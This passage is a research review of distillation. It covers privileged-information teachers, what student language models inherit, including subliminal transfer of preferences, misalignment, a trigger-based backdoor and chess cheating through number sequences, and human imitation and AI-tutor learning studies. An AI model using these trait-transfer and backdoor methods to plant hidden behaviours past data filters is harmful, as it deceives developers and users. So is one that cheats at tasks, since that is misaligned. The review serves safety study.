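The student, however, has to choose each digit before it knows the last one. Suppose it has written 011. Over many training answers that begin this way, the last digit is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often as the next digit. The student already gives each a 50% probability. The same holds at every position, so even perfect training doesn't change the student. The loss still shows a gap of log 2 per digit between teacher and student, but training cannot reduce it.

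The task is easy, since the student only has to repeat its first digit. A teacher that recommended this would succeed just as often as the other one, and the student could learn the rule completely because it can always see the first digit. We therefore can't tell much from a teacher's score about how much of its skill a student can keep.

Feng and colleagues also prove that some of the teacher's advice survives the averaging if, on average over the hidden information, it favours tokens from which the student itself is more likely to succeed. Their method, also called PAST, is meant to produce such advice. The teacher sees the reference solution and the student's complete answer, and it trains between rounds. When the answer was correct, the teacher learns to stay close to the student's probabilities. When the answer was wrong, it is rewarded for reaching the correct result and, as in π-Distill,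 penalised for straying from what the student would write.

Training the teacher and showing it the student's answer raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics from 38.6% to 48.4%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary self-distillation. Showing the teacher the answer without training it gave 43.4%, and training the teacher without showing it the answer gave 42.9%, so the gain depended on doing both. In a single run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the advantage over ordinary self-distillation was less than a percentage point.

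Ordinary self-distillation helped in this experiment, even though the student had thinking mode on and Kaur and colleagues had seen a model of the same type and size get worse. The two groups used different measures of divergence, and only Feng and colleagues capped each token's contribution. Such details may determine whether self-distillation helps or harms.

### Can the novice reconstruct the information?

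Robert and Qader propose as a general rule that privileged information is safe if the novice can reconstruct it from what is available at test time, and harmful if the novice has to guess or memorise it. This rule fits the driving program, which could recover the layout from its camera, and the legged robot, which could rebuild the information from its past. It also fits the good results for lists of steps, which a novice might learn to write for itself.

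In the two-door example, the novice can obtain the hidden information at any time for a penalty of 1, but copying the expert teaches it not to. The rule must therefore require more than access to the information. The novice must either already have the evidence when it acts or learn to look for it from something else in its training, such as a reward.

In language models it is harder to say what a student can reconstruct. A strong enough student could work out any solution from the problem, while a weak one might not manage a list of steps. Robert and Qader classify plans, corrections and error messages from running code as things a student can reconstruct, and the final answer and full solution as things it cannot. These classifications are mostly judgements, and nobody measured what the students could produce.

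The evidence for the rule is also patchier than the review suggests when it calls the rule established. The review itself says that the literature only partly supports the ranking of hints it derives from the rule. That ranking places the final answer among the riskier hints, which matches the results of Yu and colleagues but not those of Kaur and colleagues, where the final answer did less harm than a full solution. No study in the review compares all the main kinds of hint in self-distillation with the same models and tests.

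To test this directly, researchers could have the student write each kind of hint from the problem alone, before any training. They could then train identical students with the different hints and check whether the hints the student could already write were the ones that helped. They would also need a group whose teacher saw only the problem and no hint, because Qiu and Agarwal found that such a teacher can produce most of the gain, or even exceed it.

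## What a student language model keeps from its teacher

Besides the skill its developers intended to teach, a student language model may pick up its teacher's writing style, some of its factual knowledge, and traits such as a preference or a tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

The simplest method is to train the student on text that the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote the token v* at some position, the student's loss there is −log p_S(v*), as in behaviour cloning. Developers who can see the teacher's probabilities can use all of them:

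−Σ_v p_T(v) × log p_S(v)

Suppose the teacher gives "owl" a probability of 60% and "cat" 40%, but happens to write "cat". The text contains only "cat", while the probabilities also show that "owl" was more likely. With enough text, training on the teacher's text leads to the same result as training on its probabilities, because the teacher would write "owl" 60% of the time. On-policy distillation also uses the teacher's probabilities, but on text that the student wrote.

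There are two views of what a student model inherits from its teacher. One is that it inherits only behaviour shown in its training data, so developers can control what it learns by reading and filtering the data. The other is that it also inherits traits that no reader could find in the data.

### Style and facts

In 2023 many developers hoped that cheap open models could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online.

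Crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the students did no better than the same models before they were trained on ChatGPT's text, and sometimes did worse. Students improved when they started from a larger model, but not when they were trained on more ChatGPT text.

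In one example, the student was asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another. Its answer had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was wrong throughout. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss the errors. It is not surprising that the student learned ChatGPT's style better than its facts, since the style appears in every training example, while a particular fact may appear once or not at all.

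Narrower training worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers like those in a test of facts from Wikipedia. A student trained on them improved greatly on that test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. The 6,000 answers can't have covered most of the facts in the test, so the student probably improved at least partly by learning to make better use of facts from its earlier training.

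### Reasoning

Since early 2025, developers have often trained students on a teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its R1 model as the teacher and open Qwen and Llama models as the students. One of these students, which has 8 billion parameters, averaged about 68% on the reasoning tests in *ThinkSafe* (2026).

A student can reuse more of a worked solution than of a fact. A method for solving one equation also works on the next, while knowing the date of one battle doesn't help the student date another. The experiments with hints were consistent with this, since lists of steps helped students much more than final answers did. The 2023 results are therefore a poor guide to what students can now learn about mathematics or programming, although they still fit the broader pattern that students improve at what their training data cover well.

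A student can also lose skills it already had when it learns from a weak teacher. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its score for general usefulness after training on safety reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

The student's reasoning may also do less than it appears to. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) suggests that students that copy reasoning, rather than discovering strategies through reward, may produce "the form of deliberation without its full function". The paper offers this as a possible explanation for some odd patterns of refusal but does not test it directly.

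### Learning to guess

A student can learn to guess if it trains on answers it has no basis for. Suppose a teacher knows when thousands of minor painters were born, but the student doesn't. The names give no clue, and the birth years are spread evenly over 50 years. The student may memorise the birth years in its training data, but for a new name the best it can do is give each year a probability of 2%.

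The teacher never wrote "I don't know", so any probability that the student gives to those words increases its loss. The student therefore learns to name a year every time, and is wrong 98% of the time. If a test awarded 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, the student would average −0.96 and would score higher by not answering. In the same way, the novice at the two doors learned to avoid the window by copying an informed expert. On-policy distillation doesn't solve the problem, because a teacher that knows the year would also give "I don't know" a low probability.

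Whether an answer is good training data depends on which questions the student can already answer. The remedy would be to test the student on the questions before training, then leave out those it can't answer or replace their answers with "I don't know."

The confident errors that Gudibande and colleagues found fit this explanation, but their study did not measure how often students answered when they should have declined. A more recent experiment separates readiness to answer from knowledge of the answer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the four outputs of a small random neural network from its four inputs. Before the student trained on the teacher's continuations of word lists and answers to ordinary instructions, only 0.1% of its replies to these prediction questions had the required form of four whole numbers. Afterwards all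 of them did, but its predictions were slightly worse than giving the average answer every time.

The experiment shows that a student can learn the form of an answer without the knowledge behind it. Oddly, this student learned the form even though the researchers had removed every text that contained a digit. The experiment does not directly test the painter example, because the student never saw the questions during training.

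### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this kind of transfer in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The main experiment has five steps:

1. Instruct a model to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Give the teacher a few numbers and ask it to continue the sequence, thousands of times.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
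4. Train a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on GPT-4.1 mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The second group serves as a control because training on numbers could by itself change what a model says about animals.

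The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code. In another experiment, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. The student still became misaligned, even though the researchers also removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from the student's reply to a user who was fed up with her husband.

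It is less clear what the student learns about owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in such studies always favour the thing being studied, so the student might learn to prefer owls or only to mention them more readily. Using a teacher that dislikes owls could help show which it learns.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem for a student that starts with the same weights as its teacher. Let Δ be the change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix of rates at which each output used in training changes with each weight. For a small change, the teacher's outputs shift by JΔ. As Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, explain, the student's first step towards those outputs is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

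Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step points partly in the teacher's direction unless the teacher's change had no effect on these outputs. If Δ came from a small training step towards some goal, the student also moves towards that goal, whatever the training prompts are about.

A toy model has two weights, a and b. Its preference for owls is a + b, and the number it outputs is a + 0.5b. Training raises both of the teacher's weights by 1, which raises its preference for owls by 2 and its number by 1.5. A student starts from the teacher's original weights and adjusts them by gradient descent until its number matches the teacher's. This raises a by 1.2 and b by 0.6, so its preference for owls rises by 1.8, even though it trained only on the number. If the number were instead 0.5a − b, matching a rise of 1.5 would raise a by 0.6 and lower b by 1.2, so the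 student's preference for owls would fall by 0.6.

The theorem covers only the first step of training. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed all of training in another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments. The experiment uses a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three meaningless outputs. The teacher trains only on the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns to match only the three meaningless outputs, on images of random noise.

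The student recognised 55% of digits on average without ever training on one, compared with 10% for guessing. Its updates were almost at right angles to the direction that would most improve digit recognition, but on 78% of steps they had a small component in that direction. When the researchers removed this component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the three outputs as well as before.

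Zhang and Chen found that it also matters which outputs the student copies. They trained a teacher to recognise digits correctly but to confuse trousers with sandals, and a student copied only its outputs for digits. A very small network picked up about 41% of the confusion, while convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, picked up almost none. A shared starting point is therefore not enough if the trait barely affects the outputs the student trains on.

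The theorem doesn't directly explain the owl experiment, because an instruction changes the teacher's behaviour but not its weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that such an instruction acts much like a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations. When they cancelled this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. When they replaced the instruction with the vector, the student picked up the trait again. Training gave the student a similar vector, and undoing that change removed more than half of the behaviour.

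This also helped predict which traits would pass to students. Adding the vector directly could not make four of the 16 animals the model's favourite, and students did not learn to prefer those four from numbers either.

### When the effect appears

Researchers disagreed for much of 2026 about whether subliminal learning was a general effect or an accident of one training method. Most experiments on open models use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights W₀ and trains a small addition:

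W = W₀ + (α / r) × BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the addition can use, and α scales it. For a square matrix with 3,584 rows, full training adjusts about 12.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts 7,168.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at middle LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student trained with a system prompt calling it ChatGPT used the word "wolf" in 97.9% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 13% without a system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. A test with the wrong system prompt could therefore miss nearly all of the trait.

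Much of the pattern across ranks came from the learning rate. Feng, Springer and colleagues (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

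The effect also grew stronger when the student was kept close to its starting point in other ways, and when it was trained on more examples, though repeating the same examples helped less. Feng and colleagues suggest that these conditions favour simple solutions. Liking cats may be a simpler way to reproduce thousands of the teacher's numbers than learning many separate patterns. These results suggest that restricting how much a model can change may not protect it against unwanted traits, and could strengthen them.

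The effect doesn't require LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found it in a 160-million-parameter model with all weights trained by plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues had concluded that the effect in language models requires an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

Tang and colleagues also showed that the effect can occur when teacher and student don't share a starting model, but it is usually much weaker. When the two came from the same model, the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did in 97% of runs, with a median gain among those runs of 35.3 percentage points. When the models had different initial weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The strongest transfers between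 different models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

Results also vary between traits in ways that are hard to predict. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers paraphrased ordinary text. A dolphin-loving teacher raised its student's preference for dolphins from 34% to 53%, and an eagle-loving teacher influenced its student even when the text contradicted the teacher's preference. Students of owl-loving teachers showed no clear change, although a preference for owls is the best-known example of a trait passed on through numbers.

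### Skills and conditional habits

A favourite animal is a simple trait that one sentence of instructions can produce. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complex behaviour could pass from teacher to student through unrelated data when both started from the same model.

| Behaviour | Training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
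| Replying in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number sequences | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% with a male name |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Number sequences | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The French habit is a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger. The student learned both the behaviour and its trigger from data that contained neither. In the chess task, the model faces an engine it can beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board position. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher cheated no more than before.

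The training method made a large difference. The French and chess students in the table learned from the teacher's probabilities. A student that learned the backdoor from the numbers alone needed 50 times as much data and replied in French to at most 17% of prompts with female names. The student mentioned earlier had failed to predict the random network's outputs from text. When it trained on probabilities, it explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher.

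These results also suggest that a steering vector explains only part of what the student learned. None of the instructions tested made the original model count letters as well as the student. The best single vector raised the original model's accuracy to 48.8%. With that vector, the model got no answers right when a letter occurred more often than in the teacher's training examples, while the student got 11.1% right.

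A student from a different model family than its teacher did not learn letter counting from it. The student scored 9.5%, about the same as its control, though direct training on the task raised its score to 80.9%. All the students that did learn scored below their teachers, so training on unrelated data seems a poor way to teach a skill on purpose.

### A capability that stays behind

A student can also fail to inherit something that the teacher still has. Developers use *unlearning* methods to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but these methods usually only suppress it. The model stops showing the knowledge, but a little further training brings it back.

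Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean. A student with random initial weights learned to match the suppressed model's outputs. The researchers then trained both models on Korean. The teacher recovered it quickly, while the student took much longer, in some cases nearly as long as a model that had never seen Korean. They found the same when they suppressed multiplication and division and kept addition and subtraction.

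Another experiment shows why the student's starting point matters. The researchers trained the original bilingual model to match a model that had learned only English. The two models' outputs became nearly identical, but the bilingual model still recovered Korean quickly with extra training, because matching the English-only teacher had not erased what it had learned earlier. A student that started from random weights and copied the same teacher had no Korean to recover. A behavioural test before the extra training would not have distinguished the two students.

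Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues developed a compromise called UNDO. It shrinks the suppressed model's weights and adds noise to them, then repairs the damaged model by distillation from the undamaged version. With enough noise, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computation.

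### Refusals and other safety behaviour

If a student inherits the teacher's safe behaviour, it might also inherit its absence. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two teachers' tendency to refuse by subtracting a vector from their activations. The teachers then answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and copies of the original models trained on the answers. The researchers measured how often 100 harmful requests succeeded, and compared the student's rise over its control with the teacher's rise over its original state:

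τ = (student − control student) / (weakened teacher − original teacher)

For Qwen2.5 at the strongest setting, this ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61, so the student took on 61% of the damage. For Llama 2, it is (33 − 2) / (97 − 1) = 0.32. Qwen students became gradually less safe as their teachers did, while Llama students stayed safe until the teacher complied with nearly every harmful request.

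The harmless answers might have contained visible hints, such as fewer warnings. The researchers didn't test teachers altered by a random vector of the same strength, so some of the effect could come from any disturbance to the teacher of that size. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's responses to the harmful requests were garbled. The control students stayed safe, but this doesn't show that safety passes through harmless data, because they were already safety-trained at the start.

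Students don't pick up all of their teacher's safety habits. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, including almost all of 805 harmless requests. The students it taught became safer without refusing harmless requests excessively.

A student that learns from a safe teacher's written reasoning may not be safe itself. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that safety varied widely among reasoning models, whether they were trained on a teacher's reasoning or by reward. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* reports a gap in safety between teachers and students that did not depend simply on the teacher's size, and *ThinkSafe* found that larger teachers did not always give a better balance of safety and reasoning.

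Some refusal habits seem to come from the teacher's text. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* describes prompts where the first sentence of the reasoning could largely determine whether a Llama student of DeepSeek's R1 refused. Openings with similar meanings could lead to consistently different outcomes. The researchers found the same patterns in a Qwen student of R1. Since the two students started from different models, they probably learned these patterns from the reasoning they both copied.

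### What counts as shown in the data

A student must, literally, learn only from its data, as long as the data include any probabilities or scores used in training. If two teachers produced exactly the same data, identical students trained in the same way would turn out the same, whatever else the teachers knew or preferred. The suppressed Korean did not pass to a fresh student because the teacher's outputs gave it little from which to relearn the language.

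The trace of a trait may not be something a reader would recognise. Tang and colleagues took number sequences from an unaltered model and replaced every number with a random one, drawn to match only how often the biased teacher used each number at the start of its answers. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in the small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo models. Most of the trace in the OLMo models must therefore have been in something else, such as the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

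The trace can also be in the teacher's probabilities. In some of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote the text, which didn't mention the animal, and the teacher supplied only probabilities. Removing animal names from the loss sharply reduced transfer, so much of this signal was easy to identify, but filtering the text alone would not have found it.

A student can even acquire a trait from a judge model that only scores its answers, without supplying text or token probabilities. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trait passed to the student this way in 17 of 48 experimental designs. Removing the difference in scores between a biased and an unbiased judge stopped the transfer.

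A student model can inherit traits from its teacher that people cannot see in its training data. The evidence for this is strongest when teacher and student have the same starting model. In that case, searching the data for a suspected trait is a weak safeguard, and testing the student for that trait alone may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher with a favourite colour often shifted its student towards similar colours, sometimes more strongly than towards the favourite itself.

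## What people keep from a demonstrator or an AI tutor

Researchers can't train two copies of a person differently and compare them, as they can with a language model, so they infer what someone kept from that person's later choices. One way is to fit several models of learning to the same choices and see which predicts them best. Najar and colleagues, whose value-shaping rule Keßler and colleagues adapted for their board, compared decision biasing and value shaping with *model-based imitation*. In this third account of how people imitate, the learner keeps a separate estimate of what the demonstrator prefers and consults it when choosing.

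### An influence that outlasts the next choice

In the first two experiments, 24 and 44 people repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols. In the first experiment, choosing one symbol won a point 70% of the time and lost a point otherwise, while choosing the other won 30% of the time. The second experiment used odds of 60% and 40%. Between their own turns, participants watched what they believed was a fellow participant choose from the same pair, but never saw whether that player won. The other player was a program that picked the better symbol 80% of the time when simulating a skilled demonstrator and 20% of the time when simulating an unskilled one.

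Value shaping fitted people's choices best when the demonstrator was skilled, but a model that ignored the demonstrations fitted best when the demonstrator was unskilled. Value shaping also fitted best when Najar and colleagues analysed existing data from 302 people. In that dataset, the odds drifted over time and the demonstrations were recordings of real players who chose well about 84% or 60% of the time.

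To see why decision biasing did badly, suppose a learner has no preference between symbols A and B and sees the demonstrator pick A. With an imitation rate of 0.4, decision biasing raises the chance that the learner picks A next from 50% to 70%. Value shaping at the same rate raises A's value from 0 to 0.4, which makes the chance 69% if β, the learner's sensitivity to differences in value, is 2. These chances are too close to tell the two accounts apart from one choice. By the second unaided choice, the bias is gone, and the learner is back at 50% except for what it learned from the result of its first choice. With value shaping, the learner still has A's raised value in memory.

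Earlier experiments couldn't detect this difference because they alternated one demonstration with one unaided choice. Najar and colleagues sometimes let participants choose several times in a row. Their simulated decision-biasing learners followed the last demonstration less on the second unaided choice than on the first, even when the model let several demonstrations add up. Participants did not show this pattern. All the simulated learners also learned from their own wins and losses, so the comparison accounts for the possibility that people copied the demonstrator once, won, and chose the same symbol again because of the win.

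Model-based imitation also predicts a lasting influence, so the case for value shaping rests on its better overall fit. The experiments can't distinguish whether people stored a higher value for a symbol or a habit of choosing it. Every choice led directly to a win or a loss, and in such a task both predict the same behaviour, as Najar and colleagues acknowledge. Because the demonstrator never left for good, the results show that the influence lasts beyond one choice, but not how long it would last without further demonstrations.

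An unskilled demonstrator still did some harm. In the second experiment, where each person saw only one kind of demonstrator, people with a skilled one chose correctly 5 percentage points more often than they did without demonstrations, while people with an unskilled one chose correctly 4 points less often.

Participants never saw the demonstrator's results, so they had to judge skill indirectly. A model in which trust grows whenever the demonstrator picks what the learner already prefers fitted better than one with fixed trust. Judging skill this way works well for a learner who is mostly right, but a learner with a mistaken preference would trust a demonstrator who shared it and discount one who could correct it. In the data from 302 people, participants adjusted how much they imitated to the demonstrator's skill only if the researchers had told them the demonstrator's score on an intelligence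 test.

### Is agreement a reward?

Value shaping treats another person's choice as if it were a reward, but people do not necessarily experience it as one. *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* (Mauter and Liljeholm, 2026) tested whether agreeing with others works like a reward for people in general.

In the two studies, 359 people played in groups of three. On each turn a player chose between two shapes, then saw what the other two had chosen and what both shapes paid. The shapes in a pair had the same payoff distribution, so the others' choices contained no useful information. Both shapes then took on a background colour that depended on whether the player had won and how many others had made the same choice. If agreement is rewarding, people should come to like the colours that appear with it, just as they come to like colours that appear with money.

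In the first study, people were more likely to stay with a shape that had just lost if both other players had also chosen it than if neither had. Winning money made people like the accompanying colours more, but agreement with the other players had no detectable effect on how much they liked them. A model with a separate tendency to copy choices predicted behaviour better than one that treated agreement as a reward, and combining the two did not improve the predictions.

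The colour test may not have been very sensitive. In the second study, even winning money did not consistently change the colour ratings of the group that played for charity. When people in that study chose between colours, they preferred the winning ones only if the other players had disagreed with them.

These results are compatible with those of Najar and colleagues. The copying tendency in Mauter and Liljeholm's model builds up over repeated observations, so it isn't decision biasing in the sense used here. People may store a preference for what others choose without finding agreement pleasant. The situations also differed. A skilled demonstrator whose results are hidden is worth imitating, but Mauter and Liljeholm's participants had nothing to gain from copying.

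### Advice about baits, fish and causes

A demonstrator who picks a symbol gives no reason for the choice, but written advice can include one. The fishing experiment by Roberts-Gaal and colleagues can therefore better show which of the four kinds of knowledge people pass on. Advice about which bait to use dominated in the stable chains, while advice about which fish to target became common in the changing ones.

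The researchers ran 12 chains, with about 15 people in each generation. Each person read a message from the previous generation, fished 12 times, and could then edit the message before passing it on. Each bait caught one kind of fish 90% of the time and another kind 10% of the time. Some of the starting messages named the best bait, and others named the best fish.

Participants saw a market price for each catch, but the prices didn't indicate which fish counted most towards success. Nobody told them that the baits might change, or that advice from successful people was more likely to survive. Planning for a changing world therefore can't explain why the chains diverged.

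In the changing chains, 68% of the messages that mentioned a bait explained how to catch the valuable fish rather than just recommending a bait. People passed on a goal and a small piece of a world model, but a bait that had caught the valuable fish 90% of the time caught it only 10% of the time for the next reader. Causal knowledge is useful after a change only if the learner updates it or knows which part has changed.

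In the stable chains, the odds of choosing the best bait rose by an estimated 8.5% per generation, which would be about 50% over five handovers. In the changing chains the estimate was 3.3%, which could be due to chance. The two estimates are too close to firmly establish that the rates of improvement differ. People could leave the old text as it was, so the messages show which advice survived but not necessarily what each sender had learned.

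### The payoff for copying in a changing world

The model by Roberts-Gaal and Cushman also gives the average payoff for copying an action. The right action earns β and the wrong one loses β. People who learn for themselves always find the right action but pay a cost κ, so they end up with β − κ. A copier pays nothing and takes the action of a random member of the previous generation. If a fraction s of the population are copiers and a shock occurs between generations with probability Δ, a copier earns on average

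β × (1 − s) × (1 − Δ) / [1 − s × (1 − Δ)]

The formula adds up all the ways the right action can reach a copier, either directly from someone who worked it out or through one or more other copiers, with a chance of a shock at every handover.

With β at 1, a one-in-ten chance of a shock and half the population copying, a copier's average payoff is 0.5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.82. If 90% of people copy, this falls to 0.47, because most of them are copying other copiers and the action may be long out of date. Learning for oneself reduces the payoff by 0.4, to 0.6. Copiers also average 0.6 when 83% of people copy, so the population then does no better than if everyone learned alone.

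In the model, copying a goal reduces the payoff by λ. If the person observed worked out the right action alone, copying the action yields 1 − Δ on average and copying the goal yields 1 − λ, so copying the goal is better when Δ is larger than λ. The changing chains in the fishing experiment put copied actions at a greater disadvantage than the model does, because the baits reversed every generation and the previous generation's best choice was always wrong.

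In the model, shocks change which action produces an outcome, but not how good the outcome is. If the value of the fish had changed instead of the baits, people who copied goals would have had no protection.

### A tutor that gives answers and one that gives hints

An AI tutor can explain a method, offer a hint or supply the answer, and the learner often decides which. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two GPT-4-based tutors with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

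In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their books and notes (the control group), with an ordinary chatbot, or with a chatbot instructed to give hints but never the full solution. The table gives the control group's average marks as percentages. The figures for the chatbot groups are those averages plus the estimated effect of each chatbot.

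| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. Students with the hint-giving chatbot scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice but about the same in the exam. Students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving one thought they had done better in the exam.

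The ordinary chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. Its faulty reasoning lowered students' marks on those problems but had no clear effect on their marks for the matching exam problems, which should also have fallen if students had learned its methods. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had mostly copied the answers, and the message students sent most often was "What is the answer?"

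The hint-giving chatbot also had the correct solutions in its instructions, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the benefit of hints from the benefit of accuracy. But accuracy probably wasn't the main difference, since the ordinary chatbot's reasoning errors had no clear effect on the exam.

### When the assistant is always right

Another set of experiments found a similar loss with an assistant that had the correct solutions. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults a series of fraction problems. Some of the adults had a GPT-5 assistant, which disappeared without warning before the last three problems. Everyone had to solve those alone.

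In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% in the control group. This gap may be exaggerated because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the assistant could have helped weaker participants pass. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test given before the assistant was available, and the gap shrank to 71% for the assistant group against 77% for the control group. A third experiment extended the finding to reading comprehension.

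A lower score after the assistant is removed does not necessarily mean less knowledge. Participants could skip problems without penalty, and in the first experiment the AI group skipped 20% of the last three problems, compared with 11% for the control group. Some of the gap in scores therefore came from people not trying. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. Adults are unlikely to forget how to handle fractions during a session of about 15 minutes. They more likely missed some practice or became less willing to try.

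In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the controls. People who reported not using the assistant solved 89%. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between the groups could explain the results.

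Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui, which found a lasting drop in performance among undergraduates after coursework with AI.

### Learning to code with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 experienced Python users to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

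The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks. Four of the 26 controls ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code and smallest on questions about reading code. Both groups had code to read, but the controls ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. A robot's model trained only on an expert's successful runs had a similar weakness, because it had seen few failures. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to break the results down by question type, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the overall result.

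They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
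| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the controls. The two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it did best, so having it write code doesn't necessarily prevent learning. These groups are tiny, though, and more curious or capable people may have asked better questions.

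The quiz tested whether people understood the library. It did not require anyone to write a new program, so it does not show how well they could have used the library alone.

### Students who learned more with AI

At least one study found a gain rather than a loss. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 210 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. A randomly chosen group could use ordinary ChatGPT. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the ChatGPT group answered about 63% of questions correctly and the control group 56%, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. On a longer test about a week later, the difference was 0.27 standard deviations.

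The later result is especially useful because most of the other experiments tested people only minutes after they had used the tool. But the effect varied with students' grades. Students with low grades gained 0.40 standard deviations at first but only 0.03 a week later, while the advantage of those with high grades grew. Students who had been allowed AI also broke the rules more often during the test, which may have inflated the immediate gain.

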